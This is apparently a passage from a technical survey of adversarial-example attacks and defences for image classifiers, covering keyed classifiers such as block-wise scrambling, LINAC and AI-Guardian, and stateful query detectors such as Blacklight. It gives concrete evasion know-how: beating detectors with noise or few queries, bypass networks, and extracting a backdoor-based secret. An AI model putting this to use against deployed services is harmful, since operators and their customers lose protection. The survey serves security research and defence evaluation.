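| Random values drawn for each query | Yes, the defence does so every time | Yes, an old value says nothing about the next |
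| Blacklight's salt | Yes, but stored hashes become useless | The one-way hash is meant to ensure this |
| Key of the block-wise classifier | Only by retraining | Its designers say so |
| Fixed vector added to the scores | Yes | No |
| The network's weights | Only by retraining | Only in part, since attackers can train an imitation on the answers |

Replacing Blacklight's salt means starting with an empty query history, because Blacklight stores hashes instead of images, and hashes made with different salts don't match. Blacklight therefore changes the salt when it clears its database, for example once a day. An operator who discovers a leak at noon can replace the salt immediately, but the detector then loses its record of the morning's queries.

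### How much the attacker knows

*Blacklight* distinguishes three attackers by what they know about the detector. A standard attacker doesn't know that it exists. A skilled attacker knows that Blacklight is running but not how the operator has set it up. An oracle attacker knows everything except the salts, including how many pixels go into each hash and how coarsely the detector rounds pixel values.

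Each increase in the attacker's knowledge makes new attacks possible. The skilled attacker can add noise to every query, or rotate and shift the image, to try to avoid matching earlier queries. The oracle attacker can calculate exactly which pixels to change. In a test on CIFAR-10, this attacker sent 23 queries whose hashes had nothing in common before the accumulated changes exceeded the perturbation limit. When the attacker allowed as much overlap between queries as the detector tolerates, the number rose to 533.

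*Blacklight* treats this as a success for the defence, because the attacks of the time needed more queries than that. The fastest attack in its CIFAR-10 tests needed a median of 760 queries. The margin looks thinner now that RayS and DPAttack usually need fewer than 533, although those counts come from a different network and from attacks that accept any wrong label. The disguise also uses part of the permitted change, which leaves less for the attack itself. An attacker may not need full knowledge, since adding plain noise, which the skilled attacker can do, was enough to get DPAttack past Blacklight.

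Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They regard resisting such an attacker as a bare minimum that gives no evidence of how a defence will fare against later attacks. Tests against unaware attackers had gained some respectability from Carlini and Wagner (2017). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* showed that ten detectors could all be defeated even by an attacker who did not know their exact parameters. Carlini and Wagner included unaware attackers only to show that some of the detectors failed even against them. They later regretted not saying so, and asked other researchers to stop citing the paper in support of such tests.

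*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* proposes that a threat model should at least grant the attacker knowledge of the network's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to send queries. This list leaves out the training data. Knowledge of the data is separate from knowledge of the defence, since an attacker may know every detail of the defence without having seen any of the operator's photographs, or may have the whole training set without suspecting that there is a defence.

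Defences with a secret key add to the confusion over the terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box". Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, explicitly base a defence on Kerckhoffs's principle. Their attacker knows the architecture, the training and test data and the classifier's outputs, but not the key, and they call this setting grey-box. The block-wise classifier's designers also withhold only the key, but call the setting white-box. Other researchers use "black-box" for an attacker who has all the training data and can query the defence.

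### Nine defences and five amounts of training data

The third usage comes from Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021), in *Beware the Black-Box*, who measured how much an attacker gains from the training data. They tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes. Their main attacker sees only labels and makes no use of any knowledge of how the defence works. The attack has five steps:

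1. Take the share of the training pictures that the attacker holds, which is 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.
2. Send them to the defended classifier and record its labels, ignoring the original ones.
3. Train a small surrogate network on the pictures and the recorded labels.
4. Shift each picture a little in the direction to which the surrogate's answer is most sensitive, get labels for the new pictures, and train again. The attack runs four rounds of labelling and training in all.
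5. Compute adversarial examples on the surrogate and submit them.

Mahmood and colleagues call this attack adaptive because the attacker trains the surrogate on the defence's outputs. For comparison, they ran a "pure" version, in which the attacker trains the surrogate on the original labels and sends no queries until the adversarial examples are ready.

When the adaptive attack used all the training data, seven of the nine defences were less than 25 percentage points better than an undefended network on each dataset. The table gives the share of adversarial images that four CIFAR-10 classifiers handled correctly, calculated from the full results in *Beware the Black-Box*. The attack was untargeted, with ε = 0.05. k-WTA replaces a standard component of the network with one whose output is discontinuous, which makes the gradient unreliable. Odds adds noise to copies of an image and runs a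 statistical test on the resulting scores. BUZz-8 has eight networks, each with its own secret transformation of the image, and flags the image unless all eight agree. For Odds and BUZz-8, flagging an adversarial image counts as handling it correctly.

| Training data held | No defence | k-WTA | Odds | BUZz-8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 89.7% | 99.3% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% | 75.8% | 97.1% |
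| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% | 61.1% | 94.7% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% | 58.8% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% | 57.8% | 92.6% |

All four classifiers, including the one with no defence, look fairly safe against an attacker with 1% of the data, but their scores range from 13.5% to 92.6% when the attacker has all of it. A paper that tested only the weaker attacker could have reported a respectable 77.5% for k-WTA, even though k-WTA scores lower than the undefended classifier in every row of the table.

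The table doesn't isolate the effect of data, because an attacker with more pictures also sends more queries. Four rounds of labelling take at least 2,000 queries with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and at least 200,000 with all of it. The pure attack gives a cleaner comparison. With all the data and no labels from the target, it reduced the undefended network to 38.4%, about the same as the adaptive attack with three-quarters of the data. Most of the damage therefore came from having the data, and the queries added to it. (Unlike the budgets discussed earlier, these queries are a one-off cost. Once the surrogate exists, the attacker can use it on any number of images.)

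The strong result for BUZz-8 should be discounted somewhat. Three of the four people who ran the study, Mahmood, Nguyen and van Dijk, had also designed BUZz. The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 17 percentage points. The attack discards every image that the defence flags, and Mahmood and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could learn from those images. An attack designed specifically against BUZz, which Carlini and colleagues would call an adaptive attack, might do considerably better than this general-purpose one.

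The results also bear on whether white-box tests are enough. Carlini and colleagues write that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but Mahmood and colleagues deny that this always holds for classifiers.

The two positions are compatible because a defence can pass a white-box test without being robust. A classifier that resists every attacker who has its weights also resists those who lack them. But a defence such as k-WTA can defeat white-box attacks merely by spoiling the gradient they follow, which a surrogate attack never uses. A surrogate attack with all the training data fooled k-WTA on 86.5% of images.

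The attack is relevant to Kerckhoffs's argument mainly because it needs no knowledge of the design. Keeping k-WTA secret would not have hindered the attacker.

### The objection that real attackers know less

Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom work in industry, argue that academic threat models have drifted away from actual attacks. In the few recorded cases, attackers mostly guessed. Companies treat adversarial examples as a low priority, and when researchers asked practitioners about countermeasures, a typical answer was "Why do so?" The head of AI at the security company Sophos explained this by saying that criminal businesses can compute adversarial examples cheaply, and that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable signature.

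Facebook's spam filter shows how little an attacker may see of a defence. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, it has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including long series of queries, and few posts reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The outcome depends on several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer was responsible.

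They also looked for adversarial examples in the wild. A public database of AI incidents contained no case that clearly involved one. A security company gave them data on some 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data, and the ones they examined more closely used decades-old tricks.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. A good adversarial example makes a classifier confidently wrong, as the altered panda did, so a phishing page that fooled the detector this thoroughly would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

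Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, and their results support part of the objection. They found that outsiders usually either can query a model and see its outputs or have no access to it at all. They concluded that research often assumes more access to data and more queries than attackers get in practice. But they also found that every type of attack they considered was possible in some companies, and noted that some attacks need few queries. The objection about queries is weaker now, because DPAttack needs so few queries against commercial image services.

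The objection is also stronger for some systems than for others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for network intrusion detectors, which watch a company's traffic for break-ins. Outsiders aren't supposed to query these detectors, and the measurements they use depend on each other, so an attacker can't adjust one freely. An image-labelling service, by contrast, sells queries to anyone with an account, and a customer can set each pixel independently.

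An attacker can also be dangerous without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best result. It treats this as essentially the same strategy as its gradient-based attack, but with a less informed choice of changes. Most of the query attacks on image classifiers described above also work without the target's gradient. The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper is therefore a weak argument against black-box threat models, though their points about cost and limited knowledge still apply.

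The main reply to the objection is that a survey of today's attackers describes only what they know now, while a defence may stay in use for years and its design can leak at any time. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against informed attackers partly for this reason, and Shannon had made the same point about ciphers. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future. One informed attacker could also build a tool that others can use without understanding it, which would spare them the engineering work that the head of AI at Sophos described.

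Apruzzese and colleagues are right that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. Kerckhoffs's principle allows an operator to keep a design secret, which may delay some attackers, but it implies that the operator shouldn't count on the delay. A useful evaluation would test the same defence against an attacker unaware of it and against one who knows everything but the key. If the defence stops 95% of attacks in the first test and 20% in the second, it will lose most of its protection when the design becomes known.

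## Secret keys inside the classifier

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a secret that the operator can replace, and an ordinary classifier has none apart from its weights. Several research groups have therefore built keyed classifiers, in which the operator chooses a secret key and uses it to scramble every image in the same way, both during training and after deployment. The network learns to recognise scrambled images, and everything about the design except the key can be public.

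### How a key hides the gradient

Let t_K be the scrambling that belongs to key K, and f the network. The service computes

g(x) = f(t_K(x)).

Suppose t_K rearranges the pixels. In mathematical terms it multiplies the image by a permutation matrix Π, a table of zeros and ones that records where each pixel goes. The gradient that an attacker wants is then

∇ₓ J(f(Πx), y) = Πᵀ · ∇ᵤ J(f(u), y), where u = Πx.

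An attacker who has stolen the weights but not the key can't compute u, the scrambled image at which they need the slopes. Even if they had the slopes, they couldn't assign them to the right pixels, because that step (the Πᵀ in the formula) also requires the key.

The key does not make the network more robust. Rearranging pixels leaves the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances between two images unchanged, so every adversarial example for the network f corresponds to one for the keyed classifier at the same distance. The key makes these examples harder to find only for an attacker who has to compute gradients through the network. In a query attack, the service applies the key to each image, so the attacker needs neither the key nor the weights.

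Much therefore depends on whether the attacker can query the keyed classifier. Most tests of keyed defences have assumed that the attacker can't, or have tried only weak query attacks.

### One permutation for the whole image

Taran and colleagues proposed the simplest version in 2018. A single secret permutation rearranges all 784 pixels of a small greyscale image, and an ordinary network learns to classify the result. Their grey-box attacker doesn't know the key and cannot see anything inside the system. An attacker who could see the scrambled images would easily work out the permutation and defeat the defence. The key must be random, contain at least as much information as an image, and never be reused. Each self-driving car, for example, would need its own key and therefore its own trained network.

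The tests used 1,000 pictures from each of two collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST. The attacks were the one-step gradient method from the panda example and three versions of a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The table gives the error rates.

| Pictures and attack | Ordinary network, unaltered | Ordinary network, attacked | Keyed network, unaltered | Keyed network, attacked |
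| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, one-step | 1.0% | 92.1% | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 1.0% | about 100% | 3.0% | 8.6% to 14.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, one-step | 8.6% | 60.6% | 11.2% | 27.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 7.5% | about 100% | 11.5% | 12.1% to 13.5% |

Taran and colleagues appear to have computed the altered pictures on the ordinary network and then tested them on the keyed one. If so, they measured a transfer attack's success, and the fair comparison is with a second network without a key. Taran's group made that comparison later, in *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020), and found that the attacks they used transferred poorly even to an unprotected network. Some of the protection in the table therefore probably comes from using a different network rather than from the key. The 2018 tests included no query attacks, which Taran and colleagues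 left for future work.

Permuting the whole image works badly on colour photographs because image networks rely on local patterns such as edges, and the permutation scatters neighbouring pixels. In a later comparison by Maungmaung AprilPyone and Hitoshi Kiya, who designed the block-wise classifier mentioned earlier, a network using this defence correctly labelled 65.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, against 95.5% for an unprotected network. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 10%.

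### Several keys and a combined score

*Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* tries to keep the accuracy by scrambling less and using several networks. An image goes through five steps:

1. A filter looks for pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours and replaces them with a local average.
2. A discrete cosine transform splits the image into frequencies.
3. For each network, a separate key flips the signs of some values in one part of the higher frequencies.
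4. The system turns the result back into a picture, which looks almost the same as the original, and passes it to a network trained with that key.
5. The system adds up the scores from all the networks and returns the class with the highest total.

The threat model is still grey-box or black-box, and the attacker never sees the intermediate results. In the first test, the attacker computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network and submitted them to the multi-key system. On CIFAR-10, two of the three Carlini–Wagner attacks left the system's error rate no higher than an ordinary network's on unaltered images, and the third succeeded about 2% of the time. In the second test, the attacker built a complete copy of the system with different keys and used an attack that changes one, three or five pixels. This raised the error rate by at most half a percentage point. The third test was a direct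 query attack, again changing up to five pixels, which caused error rates of 35% to 80% on unprotected networks but had almost no effect on the keyed system. Accuracy on unaltered images generally improved, because combining several networks tends to correct individual mistakes.

The third test matters most for an online service, but it is weaker than it looks. An attack limited to five pixels usually has to change them a great deal, and the filter in the first step removes such isolated pixels. The filter has no key, so the result may provide little evidence about the keys. An attack that changes every pixel slightly, such as Square or RayS, would have been a better test. The paper also argues that an attacker can't fool all the networks with a single change, but it gives no proof, and adversarial examples often transfer between networks. It doesn't estimate how much work an attacker would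 need, leaving that for future research.

### Scrambling block by block

AprilPyone and Kiya kept a single network and scrambled each image in small blocks. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, they divide an image into squares, usually of 4 by 4 pixels, and leave every square where it is. Inside each square they apply one of three transformations, the same way in every square:

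- Pixel shuffling rearranges the colour values.
- Bit flipping picks half of the positions and inverts the values there, replacing v with 255 − v, as in a photographic negative.
- FFX encryption also picks half of the positions, but replaces the values there with encrypted ones. FFX is a format-preserving cipher, meaning that it turns a number into another number of the same format, here one of up to three digits.

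Because the blocks stay in place, the network can still learn the overall shape of an object. With 4-by-4 blocks, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs was 91.8% for shuffling, 93.4% for flipping and 92.3% for FFX. On ImageNet, all three reached about 72%, compared with 73.7% for the unprotected network.

The attacker in this study lacks only the key and must attack using a guessed one. At ε = 8/255, a many-step gradient attack that always fooled the unprotected network succeeded on 2% to 5% of CIFAR-10 images when the defence used 4-by-4 blocks. Under this attack, the FFX version correctly labelled 91.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 71.4% of ImageNet images. A network trained with a fast form of adversarial training scored 46.4% on CIFAR-10.

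These results depend on who holds the key. AprilPyone and Kiya describe two scenarios. In Scenario A, the provider stores the key and applies it to every image. In Scenario B, the user has to supply the key with each request, and an attacker who supplies a wrong one gets useless answers. AprilPyone and Kiya acknowledge that query attacks are possible in Scenario A and suggest countering them with several networks that vote, but they run their black-box tests only in Scenario B.

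Scenario B is an odd fit for a public image service, although AprilPyone and Kiya give such services as their example. Each network works with only one key, so the provider must either give all its customers the same key or train a network for each of them. Either way, an attacker who opens an account gets a working key. The arrangement makes more sense when the users are trusted and the attacker is an outsider, as when a company uses the classifier internally.

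AprilPyone and Kiya also report that their attacks, including the black-box ones, succeeded 100% of the time once the correct key was in use. When an attacker queries a Scenario A service, the provider applies the correct key for them, so the single-network version offers no protection against that attacker.

### Why 48! does not measure security

A 4-by-4 block of a colour image holds 16 × 3 = 48 values. Shuffling can move the first value to any of 48 places, the next to any of the remaining 47, and so on, which gives

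48! ≈ 1.24 × 10⁶¹ ≈ 2²⁰³

possible orders, far more than the 2¹²⁸ values of a 128-bit key. Someone who tried a billion orders a second would need about 4 × 10⁴⁴ years to get through them all.

Even guessing the secret order is easier than searching all 2²⁰³ possibilities. A program generates the order from a seed, and a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different orders. The attacker also doesn't need the exact order. There are 1,128 orders that differ from the correct one by a single swap, and many of these exchange values that are nearly equal in most photographs. An almost correct key gives almost correct answers, so an attacker can tell when a guess is getting closer. This wouldn't work against a cipher, where an almost correct key is as useless as any other wrong key.

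AprilPyone and Kiya tested this with an attacker who has the weights and improves a guessed key gradually, using the network's accuracy as a guide. Flipping and FFX have the same number of keys, because in both cases the key selects 24 of the 48 positions:

48! / (24! · 24!) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 2⁴⁵.

The table compares attack success on CIFAR-10 with a guessed key and with a key improved in this way.

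| Transformation (4-by-4 blocks) | Number of keys | Success with a guessed key | Success with an improved key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel shuffling | 2²⁰³ | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Bit flipping | 2⁴⁵ | 4.6% | 77.8% |
| FFX encryption | 2⁴⁵ | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Flipping and FFX have equally many keys, but the attack succeeded 24 times as often against flipping. FFX did about as well as shuffling, despite having far fewer keys. A plausible reason flipping did worse than FFX is that it changes pixel values smoothly, while FFX can turn neighbouring values, such as 100 and 101, into unrelated numbers, which leaves the attack fewer useful gradients to follow.

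Block size gives an even clearer example of a larger key space failing to provide security. Increasing the blocks from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 raised the number of flipping keys from about 2⁴⁵ to about 2⁷⁶³, but the success rate of the gradient attack with a guessed key also rose, from 4.6% to 99%.

The number of keys matters when it is very small. With 2-by-2 blocks, flipping has 924 possible keys, and an attacker with the weights could quickly try them all. A large key space rules out this exhaustive search, but an attacker can still look for an adversarial example by querying the service, using a key that is close enough, or training a substitute for the keyed classifier.

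Substitutes trained with the wrong key did not help the attacker much in these tests. Adversarial examples made on a network the attacker had trained with their own key succeeded 5.1% of the time against shuffling, 1.5% against flipping and 6.4% against FFX. This is evidence that a key makes networks differ in ways that obstruct simple transfer attacks. But a better kind of substitute defeated the shuffling defence completely.

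### A substitute for the scrambling

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) developed the better substitute to test their own keyed defence in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*. They assumed an attacker who has the weights and training data but not the key. The attacker doesn't try to recover the key, but trains a small replacement for the secret transformation that works with the stolen network and can then compute gradients through that replacement.

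Taran and colleagues had argued in 2018 that an attacker couldn't train such a "bypass" without seeing the scrambled images. Rusu and colleagues showed that the weights and the public training data can be enough. (The attacker of 2018 was not assumed to have the weights, so the result does not directly contradict the earlier claim.)

They applied the method to pixel shuffling with 4-by-4 blocks. The keyed network correctly labelled about 97% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Under the bypass attack, its accuracy was 0% at both an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. If tested only with ordinary transfer attacks, it would have appeared 69% accurate at the ℓ2 limit. The bypass attack never recovered the order of the 48 values.

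Rusu and colleagues' own defence, LINAC, uses a more complicated transformation. For every image, it trains a small neural network to output each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Training lasts only 320 steps, so the network reproduces the image imperfectly. Instead of the colours, the classifier receives 256 numbers per pixel from the small network's middle layer. The key is a 64-bit seed that fixes the small network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the pixels during training, so the same image produces different numbers under different keys.

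With the right key, LINAC labelled 93.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 wrong keys on 100 pictures each. The average accuracy was about 30%, and the best wrong key reached 57%. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so wrong keys preserve some information, but none came close to the right key's accuracy.

They then tried progressively better attacks, all without the key. The table gives the share of test images that LINAC labelled correctly under each. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly before the attack and under every attack method tried.

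| Where the attacker computes the changes | ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | ℓ2 limit of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary network | 81.9% | 86.1% |
| Ten LINAC networks with other keys | 75.6% | 83.5% |
| Ten networks using an easier variant of LINAC | 51.2% | 71.9% |
| All 23 substitute networks together | 37.0% | 68.4% |
| The bypass | 35.3% | 61.2% |

A study that stopped after the first two rows would have reported accuracy above 75%, more than twice the final ℓ∞ figure. Two of the 23 networks in the fourth row were adversarially trained, and these two produced some of the most effective transfer attacks. Combining the 23 networks with the bypass might reduce accuracy further.

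The bypass version reached 95.4% accuracy on unaltered pictures, slightly better than LINAC with the correct key, so an attacker with the weights can have a working classifier without knowing the key. Its accuracy under attack was 0%. Rusu and colleagues conclude that the network has no robustness of its own and that any protection comes from the difficulty of imitating the transformation. They describe LINAC as hindering attacks and do not claim that it is robust.

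LINAC did better than pixel shuffling, but its threat model is a poor match for an online service. It assumes that the attacker has the weights, which a service normally hides, but cannot see the keyed classifier's outputs for chosen images, which a service sells. Rusu and colleagues ran the query attack Square only against substitute models, then transferred the resulting images to LINAC. The 35.3% therefore does not measure how LINAC would fare against direct queries. The transformation also roughly doubles the computing needed for each image.

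### AI-Guardian

*AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023) uses a backdoor to build a secret into the network. A backdoor is normally an attack in which somebody trains a network to behave differently whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. Here the operator uses it as a defence, training the network to label ordinary pictures correctly but to give systematically wrong labels when the trigger is present, such as "7" for every 3. When the network is in use, the operator adds the trigger to each incoming picture and translates the label back. If an attacker computes a change that fools the network without the trigger, that change should stop working once the trigger is added.

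The secret has three parts: which pixels the trigger covers (the mask), what it puts there (the pattern), and how the labels are exchanged. Zhu and colleagues reported that the defence reduced attack success from 97.3% to 3.2%, lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.9% and increased prediction time by 0.36%. They stated that existing methods could not recover the trigger. They listed as limitations that the operator has to keep the trigger secure and that the defence has no theoretical guarantee.

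Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three parts of the secret. The attack stayed within the defence's threat model, in which the attacker has the base network, including its gradients, and can see the protected classifier's scores, but does not know the trigger or the label exchange. In tests on 100 networks trained for the purpose, Carlini recovered each part perfectly every time. On the official MNIST models, with ε = 0.25, attacks that used the recovered secret produced the chosen wrong label for 92% of images and reduced accuracy to 0%, although Zhu and colleagues had claimed 98% robustness.

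The number of possible keys again did not indicate how secure the defence was. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture can be inside or outside the mask, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible masks, but Carlini's method needs 785 queries for pictures of that size. This kind of secret is weak because the classifier's answers let an attacker learn it in small pieces. The attacker also has to make these queries only once per model, and at the 1,800 queries a minute that Google's service accepted in 2019, they take less than half a minute.

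Carlini reports that the designers acknowledged that the attack fools their defence. He thanks them for releasing their code, discussing the defence and commenting on a draft.

Some results in the AI-Guardian paper had suggested a problem before anyone attacked the defence. The paper claimed that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even at an ℓ∞ limit of 2.0, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Carlini points out that this is impossible, because an attacker with that much freedom can replace the picture with any other. The attacks used in the tests were not working properly. The paper also never defined the set of possible keys, advising users instead to try different patterns, and did not test whether queries could extract the secret. This was the obvious test for a defence that depends entirely on a secret, since Carlini and colleagues had already listed resistance to extraction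 as a condition for legitimately relying on one.

Carlini's result may not carry over directly to a classifier available only through queries. He used the base network to recover the label exchange and the pattern, and an online service would not normally publish that network. But an attacker with only query access could run a query attack directly on the protected classifier, without recovering the secret, and AI-Guardian's figures give little reason to expect the classifier to resist it.

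GPT-4, a language model from 2023, wrote all of the attack code from Carlini's instructions, although Carlini thought writing it by hand would have been quicker. This is relevant to the argument that the engineering effort deters real attackers. An expert still had to decide what to try, and several of Carlini's early ideas failed.

### How keyed classifiers differ from encryption

None of these defences is as secure as the word "key" suggests. Cryptographers usually call an encryption system secure if an attacker who can see chosen messages encrypted still cannot tell which of two new messages a ciphertext contains. Common ciphers have no absolute proof of security, but researchers have attacked them for decades and can often prove that a larger system is secure if its cipher is. The keyed classifiers described here have no comparable definition or proof.

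AprilPyone and Kiya's FFX version puts a real cipher inside the classifier, but a given pixel value always encrypts to the same value, so the cipher amounts to a fixed table with 256 entries. They note that the cipher's password makes no difference to an attacker, who can assume any password. The attacker doesn't know which positions are encrypted, and there are 2⁴⁵ possibilities.

The general idea has some theoretical support. Rusu and colleagues cite Garg and others (2020), who argue that computational hardness could protect a classifier even if adversarial examples exist close to every image, because finding them would take too long. In 2022, Rusu and colleagues still described building such a classifier for images as an open problem.

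The main obstacle to using a secret key inside a classifier is that the classifier must give similar pictures similar scores, or ordinary camera noise would change its labels. In a good cipher, by contrast, changing one bit of a message should change about half of the bits in its encrypted form, so that an attacker gets no hint of being close to a solution. The classifier's answers also depend on the key and have to be useful to customers, and an attacker can use the same answers to search for an adversarial example.

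Changing a key also takes much more computation than in encryption, because a new network has to be trained. AprilPyone and Kiya trained their CIFAR-10 network for 200 passes through the data, and Rusu and colleagues trained theirs for 1,000. A system with several keyed networks needs a new network for each key it replaces. An operator could prepare for a leak by training a spare network with a different key, which would roughly double the training computation.

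Changing the key would make the leaked one useless, and probably many of the adversarial examples computed with it, since attacks transferred poorly between keys in the block-wise and LINAC tests. An attacker who relies on queries, and so never had the key, would have to retest their old images and repeat the search for those that no longer worked, using as many queries per image as before.

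## Defences that compare each query with past queries

A secret key inside the classifier does little against an attacker who only sends queries, because the service applies the key to their queries. Stateful defences target this attacker. A query attack produces long runs of nearly identical images, and these defences use them to try to detect the attack "in the making" (*Mind the Gap*, 2025), before it yields an adversarial example.

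### The common pipeline

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe a stateful defence as a classifier with three additions: a feature extractor H, a store of past queries and a threshold τ. Each new image x goes through four steps:

1. The defence computes H(x), a compact summary that should change little when the image changes little.
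2. It compares H(x) with the summaries of stored queries.
3. If the distance to earlier queries is τ or less, it declares a collision.
4. It responds to the collision, or passes x to the classifier if there was none.

The operator can respond by banning the account, rejecting the query or returning a false answer. A mistaken ban shuts an honest customer out of the service. A mistaken rejection denies that customer only one answer, but rejection lets the attacker carry on, so it works only if the defence catches nearly all of the attack's queries. Blacklight considers false answers but decides against them, because generating plausible ones takes extra computation and some might turn out to be correct.

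Storage is finite, so the operator eventually has to delete old queries. The published designs differ mainly in their feature extractor and in whether each account has its own history or all accounts share one.

### A learned distance

Chen and colleagues keep a separate history for each account and ban the account after a collision. They chose not to compare pixels directly because an attacker could then easily avoid collisions by slightly rotating the image, which barely alters how it looks but greatly changes its ℓ2 distance from the original. Comparing pixels would also require the operator to keep full copies of customers' images, which takes up storage and creates a privacy risk.

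Their feature extractor is an encoder E, a small neural network that turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph into 256 numbers. They trained it on pairs of images. In a positive pair, the second image is an altered copy of the first, for example shifted, rotated or brightened. In a negative pair, the two images are different photographs. Training minimises

L = ‖E(xᵢ) − E(xₚ)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(xⱼ) − E(xₙ)‖²),

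where xᵢ and xₚ form a positive pair, xⱼ and xₙ form a negative pair, and m = √10. The first term pulls altered copies together. The second pushes different photographs apart until the distance between them reaches m.

For each new query, the detector averages the distances to the 50 nearest stored queries from the same account and flags an attack if the average is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold by treating the CIFAR-10 training set as honest traffic and accepting a false positive rate of 0.1%, or 50 of its 50,000 images. They note that a real service may need a lower rate.

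Using 50 neighbours is a compromise. Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces an attacker to spread queries further apart, but this gain levelled off at about 50. The detector also can't flag anything until it has stored as many queries as it averages over.

The detector clears an account's history after each detection, so it needs 50 new queries before it can make another detection. The unmodified slope attack used 325,200 queries on average and the Boundary Attack used 14,720. Both triggered about one detection for every 51 queries, which is as fast as this design allows.

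However, an attack that finishes within 50 queries triggers no detection. This hardly mattered in 2019, when attacks took thousands of queries, but DPAttack often takes 50 or fewer.

The encoder improved on plain pixel distance, triggering 481 detections per adversarial example compared with 60 when the attacker disguised each query with a strong change in brightness. But it is slow with a large history because it compares each query with every stored one. *Blacklight* reports that searching a million stored CIFAR-10 queries took 12 seconds, while the classifier itself needed 0.05 seconds. A busy service therefore cannot use a single history for all its customers.

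### Blacklight

Blacklight, by contrast, keeps one history for all accounts and rejects colliding queries without banning anyone. To make the search fast, it replaces distances with exact matches between hashes. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length number that looks random, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the number to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, the procedure is as follows:

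1. **Quantise the pixels.** Blacklight adds a secret salt to each pixel value, wraps the result round at 255, and rounds it down into bins 50 levels wide: Q(x) = ⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / 50⌋. Each position in the image has its own salt value, which stays the same from one query to the next.
2. **Cut the image into windows.** It writes the pixel values in a single line and takes every run of 20 consecutive values, which gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 overlapping windows. For ImageNet pictures, each window has 50 values.
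3. **Hash each window.** It uses a standard one-way function, SHA-3, with a second secret salt.
4. **Keep 50 hashes.** It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint. Since hashes look random, this is in effect a random sample of the windows, but an unchanged image always gives the same sample.
5. **Compare fingerprints.** If any stored fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with the new one, Blacklight rejects the query. Otherwise the original image, without the rounding, goes to the classifier.

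A pixel value of 120 plus a salt of 90 gives 210, which falls into bin 4. If the attacker raises the pixel to 121, it stays in bin 4, and the hash of every window containing it stays the same as long as the other values in the window also stay in their bins.

Blacklight keeps an index that lists, for every hash, the earlier queries containing it. It looks up the new query's 50 hashes and finds the earlier query that appears most often, so it doesn't have to compare the new fingerprint with each stored one. With a million stored CIFAR-10 queries, this took 4 to 8 milliseconds, and the fingerprints fitted into 2 GB.

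### The chance that two images match

Suppose two images each have N hashes, of which D differ and N − D are the same. With 50 hashes in each fingerprint, the earlier version of *Blacklight* gives an upper bound on the probability of a match:

P(match) ≤ Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50), summed over k = 26, …, 50.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The sum is the chance that more than 25 of 50 hashes drawn at random from the first image also belong to the second. In tests on CIFAR-10, the measured rate was close to this bound.

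Take an attacker who raises every pixel value by one level, the smallest change an 8-bit image allows. Of the 255 possible salted values, six are at the upper edge of a bin (49, 99, 149, 199, 249 and 254), so a pixel value changes bin with probability 6/255, or 2.4%. A window keeps its hash only if all 20 of its values stay in their bins, which has a probability of

(1 − 6/255)²⁰ ≈ 62%.

The two images therefore share about 1,896 of their 3,053 hashes, and D is about 1,157. With these numbers, the formula gives a 95% chance of a match. The table shows how quickly this chance falls as the images share fewer hashes.

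| Share of hashes in common | D | Chance of a match (upper bound) |
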